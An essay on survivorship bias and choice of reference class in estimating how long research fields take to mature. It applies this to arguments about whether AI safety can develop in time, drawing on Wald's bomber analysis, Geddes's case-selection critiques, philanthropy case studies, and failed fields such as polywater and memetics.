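# Survivorship bias and reference-class choice in historical arguments about how fast scientific fields can be built

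## The argument that past fields took too long

People who make historical arguments about the growth of science use the record of past research fields to forecast how long a new field will take to develop. A field, such as quantum computing, is a community of researchers with shared problems, methods and ways of training newcomers. Some fields grow because scattered researchers find the same problem interesting. Others get help from field-building, which is deliberate work to start or enlarge a field, for example by funding posts, courses and conferences. Both kinds tend to have an early period when a few people disagree about what the main questions are, and forecasters want to know how long that period will last.

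To estimate how long a new field will take, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate a frequency or typical duration for a new case. For an insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver, the reference class is drivers of about that age, and the insurer looks up their accident rate. For research fields, the forecaster estimates the time to maturity, which is the number of years from a field's starting point to an end point. The figure means little until the forecaster names both points.

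Much of the recent interest in such forecasts concerns AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Its best-known branch is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend. People often use the two names interchangeably, which matters when somebody asks how old or how far along "the field" is. The forum post *PSA*, by two AI safety researchers who do not work on alignment themselves, argues that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while much of the rest of the community contributes only indirectly.

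AI safety also lacks the usual records that historians would use to date its progress. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that has built its own ways to circulate results because peer review is too slow for it. Some of its members expect human-level AI so soon that writing a paper seems a poor use of time. Counting journals and journal articles would therefore understate how much work the field does.

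### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the historical argument runs like this:

1. Past research fields needed about T years to mature.
2. AI safety resembles those fields in whatever set their pace.
3. AI safety has fewer than T years in all, counting the years already behind it, before the AI systems arrive that it needs to be ready for.
4. So AI safety will not mature in time.

Premise 3 is the inequality A + R < T, where A is the present age of the field and R is the number of years remaining. People often shorten it to "less than T years remain", which omits the years the field has already had.

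Other writers reach the same pessimistic conclusion in different ways. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares person-years of effort with those of past engineering projects and concludes that the field is not on track to finish in time. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the prospects are poor without a science of artificial minds. Unlike these arguments, the historical one requires no opinion about how hard alignment is, only an estimate of how long groups of researchers usually take to become productive. This makes it simple to state. It is also hard to rebut, because a promising technical result does not obviously count against it.

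### The claim of thirty to forty years

The bluntest statement of premise 1 is a comment in an online forum discussion of alignment research. The commenter argues that the first researchers to take up a new problem have such compelling ideas that talented young people adopt their way of seeing it and spend their early careers adding details to the founders' models. On this account, it takes at least 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to develop serious criticisms, or to find common ground between founders who had talked past each other. The commenter concludes that major, intellectually demanding new fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to become "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine research within a framework that its practitioners have stopped arguing about.

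The commenter then applies this to alignment, which they estimate is 10 to 15 years old, and concludes that the field needs at least another 25 to 35 years to reach even modest maturity and usefulness. But a field that needs 30 to 40 years and has already had 10 to 15 has 15 to 30 left. On these figures, the commenter's estimate is ten years too high at the low end and five years too high at the high end.

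The commenter also cannot think of a single historical case in which people sped this process up. This second claim matters more for anyone thinking of spending money on field-building.

This evidence is thin. The commenter names no fields and gives no dates, relying instead on a general impression of how new academic fields progress. Failing to think of a counterexample is also weaker evidence than searching for one and finding none. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a possible counterexample in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought. Ten years earlier, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and did not know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. The commenter could answer that having hundreds of practitioners does not make a field normal science, and that "usually"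 allows for exceptions. Both replies are reasonable, but the first shows how much the claim depends on the chosen end point.

The mechanism is more credible than the number. The comment was a reply to an essay which argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a talented newcomer tends to start a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's. The essay includes a deliberately crude model in which every founder's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that particular path. Ten founders who start together would then finish no sooner than one, because the work on each path is serial and adding people does not shorten it.

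The essay concedes that real paths differ in length, so extra founders help somewhat by raising the odds that one of them has picked a short path. As an invented example, suppose *n* founders start at once, and each path independently takes between 20 and 40 years, with all lengths equally likely. The expected length of the shortest path is then 20 + 20/(*n* + 1) years, which is 30 years for one founder, 24 for four and 22 for nine. Nobody finishes in under 20 years, however many founders join. If fields work this way, adding founders soon stops helping much, and only shortening the individual paths can lower the 20-year minimum.

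On this point the essay is less pessimistic than the comment beneath it, since the essay's author thought that support staff and a few like-minded colleagues might make a single leading researcher about twice as fast. Cutting a 30-year path to 15 years would be an enormous gain for a field that needs results soon, and paying for colleagues and support staff is the sort of thing field-builders do. So even if one fully accepts the serial-work argument, it doesn't show that the process can't be shortened. It suggests that spending on more founders helps less than it seems to, and that spending on the ones already at work might help more.

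### Four timescales and what they measure

Thirty to forty years is only one of several estimates. Ben Snodin, working with Megan Kinniment, found a median of 18 years among technology fields. Ditkoff and Grindle's *Audacious Philanthropy* gives a median of about 45 years for large social-change campaigns, such as the one for marriage equality in the United States. As an example of how slowly scientists come to agree on a danger, the blog Planned Obsolescence cites the roughly eighty years between the chemist Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of global warming and something like a scientific consensus, though it adds that agreement about AI might come much faster.

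Lined up by size, these look like four answers to one question. The starting and end points show otherwise.

| Figure | Source | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 years | Forum comment on alignment | A first generation of researchers takes up a fresh problem | Normal science, no longer tied to the founders' ideas |
| 18 years (median) | Snodin | Someone first works on the technology on purpose | The field can attract money and people without relying on a few backers |
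| About 45 years (median) | Ditkoff and Grindle | No common starting point | Impact on a large scale |
| About 80 years | Planned Obsolescence | One scientist publishes an estimate, in 1896 | Something like a scientific consensus |

Snodin's end point is establishment, which depends on the health of the research community and doesn't require the community to have solved anything. By this standard, quantum computing was not yet established in 1993 but was by 1996. Shor's algorithm, a method by which a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers, appeared between those dates, and parts of the US government began to organise workshops and invite research proposals. Physicists had only just built the first quantum logic gate by then. Fusion power also counts as established, although no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid when Snodin wrote, so a field can evidently be established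 for decades while its central problem remains unsolved.

Ditkoff and Grindle measure to the opposite extreme, the point when the world has visibly changed. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Key Ingredients for Donors Seeking Audacious Changes* (2017), they and two colleagues call this end point "widespread results". For child car seats, that means something like the 98% of American children who were riding in one by 2006. Getting there takes laws, advertising, manufacturing and a change of habit among millions of parents as well as research, and the 45 years include all of these.

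Scientific consensus is another kind of end point. The eighty years after Arrhenius ended in broad agreement that a problem existed, but not in a remedy. The end date is not fixed either, since Planned Obsolescence also gives a figure of 94 years by counting to the first assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Changing the starting point changes the figures just as easily. The slowest of Snodin's established fields is clean meat, grown from animal cells without slaughter, at 63 years. That count runs from the 1950s, when Willem van Eelen began trying to develop it, to 2013, when a laboratory-grown hamburger was tasted on television. Researchers published a roadmap for large-scale production around 2005, and counting from then would give about 8 years. The summaries of the social campaigns start with different kinds of events, including a law (apartheid), a vaccine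 (polio, in 1955) and the first services of their kind (hospice care, in the late 1940s). Starting with the vaccine leaves out the research that produced it. The climate figure starts at an earlier stage than any of these, with one man's calculation, before there was anything that could be called a field.

A single field could legitimately yield several of these numbers, depending on which events in its history one picks. A field can be well funded long before its members stop disputing the basics, so the 18-year figure does not refute the 30-to-40-year claim, even though seven of Snodin's eight established fields took less than 30 years. The 45 years that campaigns took do not support that claim either.

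For AI safety, the end point that matters is presumably that the field has methods developers can rely on, and that developers use them. None of the four figures measures that. The forum comment comes closest on reliable methods, since it is about maturity and applicability, but it is also the only one with no data behind it. The social campaigns come closest on use. The argument needs the same end point in premises 1 through 4, and it is easy to switch by mistake, for instance by taking T from the time societies needed to adopt a remedy and then concluding that researchers will not find one.

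### How much time people think remains

Late-2026 estimates of R run from about a year to decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030; earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put that chance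 at about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Forecasts from earlier in 2026 also vary widely. Ord's median in the Forethought essay is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In the group's next forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one contributor gives that milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

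These forecasters are also timing different events, and an automated coder could arrive well before anything able to seize power. Still, the dates are close enough together to test premise 3. On the forum comment's figures, correctly subtracted, alignment needs another 15 to 30 years. It has about 4 years if AI matches every expert by 2030, about 12 on Ord's median and about 14 on Erdil's. All three are too short, though Ord's distribution is so wide that a good part of it lies beyond 15 years, so on that forecast the conclusion is only a probability. If T is 18 years instead of 30 to 40, and the field's age is still the comment's, alignment needs only another 3 to 8 years. The field would then finish well before Ord's or Erdil's median date, but might not finish by 2030. The choice of T can therefore matter more to this argument than a decade's disagreement about when AI will arrive.

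Survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed a selection as if they were all the cases, affects premise 1. T comes from fields that lasted long enough for someone to write their history, and the would-be fields that collapsed or never took hold are mostly missing from the record. The choice of reference class affects premise 2. A forecaster who compares AI safety to fields that governments or foundations planned and paid for may get a different T from one who compares it to fields that grew out of researchers' own curiosity, before either has examined AI safety itself. Premise 3 uses the same T, so it inherits errors from both sources, along with any error in the field's age or in the AI forecasts.

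## Survivorship bias in histories of scientific fields

The missing fields cause survivorship bias in the estimate of T when the process that removed them from view is related to how fast they grew. A fire that destroyed the records of every field whose name starts with M would leave historians with fewer cases, but the average of the rest would be about as good a guide as before, because the first letter of a field's name has nothing to do with how fast the field grew.

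The size of the error has a simple formula. Let X be the quantity of interest, and let S equal 1 for cases that stay visible and 0 for the rest. The average of X among the visible cases, minus its average among all cases, is

Cov(X, S) / P(S = 1),

where the covariance on top measures how far X and visibility rise and fall together, and P(S = 1) is the share of cases that stay visible. If X and visibility are unrelated, the error is zero. For a given covariance, the error grows as the visible share shrinks. For research fields, nobody has measured either number.

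### Wald's missing planes

The usual illustration comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers in 1943 saw that returning bombers had most of their holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there had not come back.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked this story against the documents. Wald, who worked in a statistics group at Columbia University that served the military, left eight memoranda on aircraft damage. Five concern the chance that a plane survives a given number of hits. Only one deals with different parts of the plane, and none contains any advice about armour. Casselman at first thought there was very little evidence for the best parts of the story, but added a postscript after a reader pointed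 out a note by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Wald's. Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. His note supports the story's account of the officers' mistake, but not the scene in which Wald corrects them.

The mathematics in the memoranda is more useful than the legend. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through a made-up raid in which 400 bombers go out and 359 return: 240 untouched, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Assume that enemy fire accounts for every loss, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, however many hits came before. Then only a fraction q² of the planes with two hits get home, so the number that took two hits in all must be 29/q². The same reasoning applies to the other groups, and together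 they must add up to the 160 planes that took any hits:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

Wald assumes that hits land on each part of the plane in proportion to its surface area. Under this assumption, engine hits are more dangerous than fuselage hits, even though the returning planes have 39 hits on the engines and 78 on the fuselage. The engines make up 27% of the surface but have only 19% of the holes, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is (0.193/0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61, where 0.85 is the chance of surviving a hit anywhere on the plane. An engine hit therefore destroys the plane 39% of the time, compared with 5% for a fuselage hit.

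Wald could do this only because he had information that did not come from the returning planes, including where hits land in general. He thought investigators could work that out from the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets, and he pointed out that the problem has no solution without it. If all the holes on returning planes are in one area, either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal, and the surviving planes look the same in both cases.

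The other piece of information was the number of planes that took off, which was 400. Without that number, the same 359 returning planes, with the same holes, could have come from a raid of 359 in which hits were harmless or a raid of 748 in which half of all hits were fatal. Historians of science have the same problem. They have a fairly good list of the fields that became established, but no list of all the fields that people tried to build.

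### Selection on the outcome

In Wald's example, enemy fire determined which planes came back to be examined. Researchers can also skew a sample themselves by choosing cases because they had the result to be explained. This is selection on the outcome, or what political scientists call selection on the dependent variable.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly survivorship bias can mislead researchers. Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries had grown so fast repeatedly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible explanations, for example that repression attracts foreign investors or keeps skilled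 labour cheap for exporters.

Geddes scored the repression of workers in developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or very severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Her sample was Taiwan plus every developing country in the World Bank's data, minus some special cases such as Communist states, rich oil exporters and very small countries. The relationship between repression and growth disappeared in this larger group. Repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a test with only two variables cannot do that, but her test removed the evidence that had made the theory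 look obvious.

The selection can also be indirect. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth. Nobody had picked those countries for their growth rates, but East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region mostly meant choosing fast-growing countries. A historian who studies only fields with departments at major universities makes the same mistake, probably without noticing.

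Geddes found a similar weakness in Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, in which foreign military pressure starts the process. Skocpol had chosen France, Russia and China because they had revolutions. She had checked some later steps of the theory against countries without revolutions, but not this first step. Geddes tested it on Latin American countries with the social structure that the theory requires. She found seven severe military defeats that were not followed by a revolution within 20 years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and one case that fitted the theory, Bolivia.

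A feature common to every successful field, such as a charismatic founder or a patient donor, may have been just as common among the failures. Looking only at successes can also hide a real cause. Suppose half of all research problems are easy and half are hard. Without funding, an easy one takes 20 years and a hard one takes 40, and funding halves both times. Suppose also that any group that hasn't solved its problem after 30 years breaks up. All the funded groups succeed, in 15 years on average. Of the unfunded groups, only those with easy problems succeed, in 20 years. A historian comparing the successes would find that funding saves 5 years on average, when it really saves 15. So even if the funded and unfunded fields in the history books matured at similar speeds, that would not show that money cannot speed up a field.

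### Errors that look similar

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Ditkoff and Grindle write that great social reforms were moon shots before they became "inevitable success stories in retrospect". Hindsight bias is an error about how likely an outcome looked at the time, while survivorship bias is an error about which cases are on the list. A historian with a perfect list of every field ever attempted could therefore still show hindsight bias. The two reinforce each other, because someone who never reads about failures has little to remind them that the successes could have failed.

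A different problem is what historians call Whig history, which presents the past as a series of steps towards what people now believe and leaves out the dead ends. This distorts the account of a field even when the choice of field is fair. It can change T directly, since an author looking for the first person to have had the modern idea will tend to find an early starting date. The stopping date also matters. Geddes describes an essay on inflation in Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman, whose account ended in 1961 after two years of unusually low inflation and suggested that the country was learning to control it. Figures for the following decade showed no sign of this. A history of a research field that stops in a good year could mislead in the same way.

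Survivorship bias can arise without any intent to cherry-pick. In *How the Cases You Choose*, Geddes imagines sixteenth-century states that failed to adopt some military innovation, lost their wars and were absorbed by their neighbours. Every state still standing in the eighteenth century would have the innovation, so even a complete survey of them could not show how much it had mattered. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith argue that a similar bias affected research on oil. Studies covering all the world's countries had suggested that oil helps autocrats stay in power. But on the Arabian Peninsula, they argue, oil also affected which territories became sovereign countries, and so which ones entered the data. After they corrected for this, oil's effect on the survival of autocracies was negligible.

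A historian can avoid cherry-picking by announcing a selection rule in advance, such as taking every field with an entry in a particular encyclopaedia, and sticking to it. But this does nothing about survivorship bias if the failed fields never got an entry.

### Three filters between a field and the history books

A would-be field can influence an estimate of T only if it survives long enough to be recognisable as a field, it leaves a written record, and an analyst picks it.

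Together, the three can have a large effect even when each is modest. In this invented example, 100 groups try to start a field, and 20 eventually reach establishment, the end point in Snodin's study.

| Stage | Became established | Did not | Share established |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Lasted ten years | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Have a written history | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Picked by the analyst | 8 | 2 | 80% |

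The odds of success start at 1 to 4. Survival doubles them, the written record multiplies them by four, and the analyst's choice of cases doubles them again, which makes 4 to 1. Nobody in the example has behaved badly, and the analyst included two failures. An analyst who noticed the problem and studied every field with a written history would still find a success rate of 67%, because the analyst controls only the last filter.

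Survival is the hardest filter to study because a group that breaks up after three years may never have had a name. A line of work can also disappear from the list of fields because it succeeded and a larger field absorbed it.

The survival of Wald's memoranda shows how much the written record depends on luck. According to Casselman, Wallis kept a box of loose papers when the statistics group closed in 1946, and found it again when he moved house around 1980. He gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who read everything, judged most of it not worth preserving, and saved only a package of items by Wald. The memoranda needed this luck even though Wald was a famous statistician who had worked for the winning side in a world war. People whose field collapsed have less reason to keep their papers, and fewer others would want to read them.

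Who writes a field's history also depends on whether the field succeeded. Bioethics had five book-length histories in English by 2013, one of them written by someone who had helped write the Belmont Report, among the field's most influential documents. Successful fields produce people with the time, standing and motive to write such books. If a failed field has a historian, that person is often a former member with a grievance or a critic who wants to make an example of the field.

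Analysts then tend to choose cases that seem instructive and have good sources. Both are sensible reasons, and both favour successes.

### Fifteen successes from Bridgespan

The median of about 45 years for large social campaigns comes from *15 Success Stories of Audacious Philanthropy for Large-Scale Social Impact*, a study by Bridgespan, a firm that advises philanthropists. The study openly fails the third filter, because Ditkoff, Grindle and colleagues (2017) wanted to know why some efforts had "defied the odds" and so collected efforts that had. None of the fifteen is a research field. They include *Sesame Street*, the 911 emergency number and a campaign for better wages for Florida's tomato pickers.

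A sample like this can show how long successes took. Nearly 90% of the fifteen, which works out to thirteen, took more than 20 years. Ditkoff and Grindle use this mainly as a warning to donors who expect to transform a country in five years, and it is useful for that. But the sample consists of very large successes, and smaller campaigns may have taken a different amount of time.

The sample cannot show the odds of success. Suppose a donor starting a campaign today wants to know the chance that it will succeed within 45 years. The fifteen cases suggest that about half of the campaigns that succeed do so by then, so the donor's chance is about half the share of campaigns that ever succeed. If half of all campaigns eventually succeed, the chance is 25%. If one in twenty does, it is 2.5%. The fifteen cases are equally compatible with both. Ditkoff and Grindle acknowledge that campaigns fail,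 and they mention climate change and American public education as causes where donors have spent heavily without transforming anything, but neither is in the sample.

Nor can the sample show what caused the successes. Bridgespan's team identified five practices:

- building a shared understanding of the problem
- setting winnable milestones, with a compelling message
- designing for massive scale
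- creating demand instead of assuming it
- changing course when something fails

All five practices played a part in all fifteen initiatives, the same pattern as labour repression in the five fast-growing countries. Ditkoff and colleagues concede that their data set is too small to establish a causal connection. But even a study of 1,500 successes that all followed the five practices would not show how many failures had followed them too. The advice to persist for decades has the same problem, because a campaign that ran for forty years and achieved nothing would also have been persistent.

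This doesn't make the advice bad. Some of it is close to common sense, and the authors say only that it may improve a donor's chances. But it does mean that the 45-year figure is less widely applicable than people sometimes assume. It can't be used to estimate how likely a new effort is to succeed, and an argument about AI safety needs that probability as well as a typical duration.

### Muehlhauser's case studies

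The most relevant collection of histories for field-building is Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, among other causes. Muehlhauser wanted lessons it could apply to its work on AI risks. His main conclusion is that most of the obvious ways to build up a young field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, have been tried before and often work.

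"Often" is a claim about frequency, so it matters where the cases came from. Muehlhauser drew on Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of giving, *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, suggestions from colleagues and his own knowledge. The earlier work included a spreadsheet, linked from Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, of cases from one book, *Casebook for The Foundation* (Fleishman, Kohler and Schindler, 2007), which contains 100 short accounts of "extraordinary foundation impact". The histories Open Philanthropy commissioned had a similar slant. According to its *History of Philanthropy*, they focus on cases that look, at first glance, like strong examples of philanthropy having a major effect. The *Almanac* does not obviously correct for this, since its publisher, Philanthropy Roundtable, promoted it in *Philanthropy Winter 2016* (2016) with the words "Great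 Donors" and "Major Achievements".

Muehlhauser chose cases from this pool partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as it appeared to Open Philanthropy in mid-2016, and partly because helpful sources were available. The first criterion need not favour successes, because nobody knew how AI safety would turn out. The second deliberately applies the written-record filter, though it is hard to see what else he could have done, since a case without sources would have taught him nothing.

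He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but formed quicker impressions of the other cases, and he warns that those impressions are more likely to be wrong. He wanted to spend less than 10 hours on the conservative legal movement in the United States, and he relied mainly on one book, by the political scientist Steven Teles. That was a reasonable choice, because he rated it perhaps the most impressive of more than 50 book-length histories he read or skimmed for the project. But it means the quality of the case depends heavily on one scholar's judgement.

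Muehlhauser included failures, which was an important improvement on Bridgespan. Two of the eight cases in the write-up, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very little over several decades. But both had lasted for decades and had books written about them, so they had passed the first two filters. A field that fell apart after three years was very unlikely to be included. Muehlhauser also chose the cases for what they could teach, not to represent all attempts, so two out of eight should not be read as a failure rate.

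The claim that the obvious methods often work is therefore plausible but untested. Testing it would require finding out how often failed attempts to build a field also had workshops, fellowships and professorships. Some of the most useful evidence in the collection comes from comparisons within a single case. Teles found that a first generation of conservative public-interest law firms achieved little, while a second, organised differently, won important cases before the Supreme Court. This comparison includes a failure, though it is still subject to selection because both generations belong to a movement that succeeded.

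### What successes can teach

Successes are still worth studying, because a single success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, however the historian found it. Ditkoff and Grindle describe a campaign to get motorcycle riders in Vietnam to wear helmets. The philanthropist Chuck Feeney's foundation made one of its first grants to the campaign in 2000, a helmet law took effect in 2007, and the share of riders wearing helmets rose from under 30% to about 95%. This case is evidence against the claim that millions of people cannot change a habit within a decade, even though Bridgespan picked it because it worked.

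One could give this kind of answer to the forum commenter who could not think of anyone speeding up the growth of a field. It would require both a field that grew quickly and some idea of how fast that field would have grown without help, which is rarely clear. Muehlhauser got the sense from his reading that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he adds that it is hard to know for sure.

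Successes also show how a result came about. The American campaign for same-sex marriage lost a ballot in California in 2008, and its donors then paid for polls and focus groups. These showed that many voters thought couples mainly wanted the legal benefits of marriage, and that this reason did not move them. The campaign began to talk about love and commitment instead, and started winning. No one could have found that explanation in a table of durations. Geddes thinks studies of successes are ideal for working out in detail how things happen and for finding plausible causes, but she objects to treating them as tests of those causes.

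There is also a practical argument for choosing cases deliberately. Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that choosing a very small sample at random creates serious problems of its own. If one would-be field in ten succeeds, a random sample of five will contain no successes 59% of the time. A historian with time for only five cases would sensibly choose some successes and some failures that resemble them in other ways.

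*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, explains why this bias matters even to researchers who want to explain only one case, such as a historian studying the success of bioethics. The claim that donors made bioethics succeed implies that it would have done worse without them, and the best evidence for that includes cases where donors spent money on the same things and no field developed.

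## Fast failures, slow non-starters and absorbed fields

Finding failures to compare with bioethics means looking in several places, because would-be fields disappear in different ways. A fast failure collapses within a few years, usually leaving little more than a burst of papers. A slow non-starter carries on for decades without becoming established. An absorbed field succeeds, but another field takes it over, and few people then think of it as having its own history.

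### Polywater

In 1962 the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very narrow glass tubes was denser than ordinary water and had a lower melting point. Most Western scientists heard of the work only in 1966, when Deryagin spoke at a conference in London, according to Slate (2013). In 1969 an American group published a confirmation in the journal *Science*, and the substance became known as polywater.

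Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted the publications that followed scientific claims, including cold fusion, the 1989 claim by two chemists that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment.

| Year of the literature | Polywater (year 1 = 1962) | Cold fusion (year 1 = 1989) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 246 |
| 2 | 0 | 320 |
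| 3 | 2 | 177 |
| 4 | 3 | 96 |
| 5 | 8 | 96 |
| 6 | 18 | 65 |
| 7 | 20 | 54 |
| 8 | 55 | 73 |
| 9 | 132 | 49 |
| 10 | 129 | 53 |
| 11 | 56 | 31 |
| 12 | 13 | 29 |
| 13 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 445 | 1,309 |

More than half of all polywater publications appeared in 1970 and 1971. Two years later the annual count had fallen by 90%, after chemists found that the samples were contaminated. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* described an analysis that found lipids and other ingredients of human sweat in Deryagin's polywater, which even a careful chemist could have let into the porous glass. Deryagin at first insisted that purified samples still behaved strangely, but Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that he had come to agree that impurities explained the results.

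The speed of this failure depends on the starting point, as does a successful field's time to maturity. Polywater lasted 12 years from the first papers to the last, 7 from the London talk to Deryagin's concession, and 4 from the American confirmation to that concession. The last figure best describes the experience of most people who worked on it.

Ackermann treats polywater as a research field, though a short-lived one. It had a shared problem but little time to train anybody. Its researchers came from many disciplines. No single subject area accounted for more than 40% of the papers in the journals Ackermann examined, and a third were in multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. Presumably most of the researchers could return to their earlier work. That would help explain why a fast failure leaves so few traces, because it has no departments to close and few careers that depended on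 it.

Polywater is also unusually well documented for a failure. It was famous and faintly comic, and Felix Franks published a book about it in 1981. A would-be field that stopped after 30 dull papers would be much harder to find, and there may be far more of those.

Ackermann hoped to find signs that distinguish failures like polywater from ordinary science. Four of six candidate signs held up in both cases: a few papers that started the research, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, the same pattern in the number of papers, and contributions from several disciplines. But Ackermann compared these cases with the average of all scientific literature, which mostly grows slowly, and not with successful fields that had grown just as fast. Earlier work that Ackermann cites had found influential first papers and very rapid growth in the first two years of research on pulsars, which are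 real. So while a literature is still growing, these signs may show only that people are excited. The fall does distinguish a failure, but by then the failure is already apparent.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperature after medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, but by 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology, which small groups have promoted since the mid-1980s, is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. The field popularised the word "nanotechnology", but when the US government began large-scale funding under that name in the early 2000s, most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler was largely left out.

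In the case studies for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser noticed a similar history in both fields. Their advocates sought a broad popular audience before they had done much technical work. They also wrote dismissively about the scientists in neighboring fields, cryobiologists and chemists, who were the natural source of recruits and money. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly assumed it was bringing in large grants.

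Cryobiologists then worked to exclude cryonicists. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists' professional societies declined to promote members with links to cryonics and changed their bylaws to keep others with such links from joining. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own.

Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this mattered. Most relevant scientists doubt the claims that both fields rest on, and those doubts might entirely explain the slow growth. Another reason for caution is that some successful fields in the same collection antagonized people in established ones. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that economists of law such as Richard Posner would spend six weeks on family law and then publish articles explaining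 that everyone in it was completely wrong. Law and economics still prospered, as did bioethics, even though bioethicists annoyed many doctors.

The successful fields had advantages that might have protected them. Posner's critics conceded that the articles were partly right, and the bioethicists had moved into a subject that American doctors were neglecting. Rudeness may therefore do much more harm to a field that has no results to show and needs help from neighbouring fields. Two failures and two successes are too few to establish that, but the successes are evidence against the simpler claim that antagonising an established discipline is enough to stop a new one.

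It is also too early to be sure that either field has failed for good. This is an example of censoring, where we know only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. An observer in 2017 could say that cryonics had gone about fifty years without becoming established, but not that it never would. The same caution applies to the two of Snodin's ten technology fields that had not become established.

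### Memetics and its journal

Memetics falls between these examples. Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a slogan, that spreads by copying, roughly as a gene does. By 1997, enough people wanted to turn this idea into a science that they founded a peer-reviewed online journal, the *Journal of Memetics*, which closed in 2005. In its last issue, Bruce Edmonds argued that the comparison with genes had not helped researchers explain or predict anything they couldn't have without it.

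Memetics failed in 8 years if we count from the launch of its journal, but in 29 if we count from Dawkins's book, which makes it look more like a slow non-starter. The journal's closure is a clearer end date than most failures have, although it didn't end all interest in the subject. Other researchers kept studying how culture spreads, calling their field "cultural evolution" and mostly using models that do not need discrete units of culture.

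The word "meme" became very common, though with a different meaning. Someone who judged memetics by how often people write "meme" would wrongly conclude that the field was one of the great successes of the past fifty years.

### Law and economics, and other absorbed fields

A completely absorbed field would be nearly impossible to document, because part of being absorbed is disappearing from the record as a separate field. The best-documented cases are therefore fields that were only partly absorbed.

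Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, is a good partial case of an absorbed field. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, a legal scholar and fundraiser, later organised courses that taught economics to law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Of 33 economics students who received fellowships to take law degrees, 16 took academic posts, mostly in law schools. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of Teles's history, the approach was becoming part of mainstream academic law by the 1980s.

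Law and economics was only partly absorbed, since it kept its name and some of its own centres. Even so, a list of independent fields could miss this success, because a historian might reasonably treat it as a change in how lawyers reason, especially since a judge can use the ideas without belonging to any community of specialists. Its time to maturity is also ambiguous. The new approach took about forty years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to enter an old profession, but the first group of scholars at Chicago was productive much sooner.

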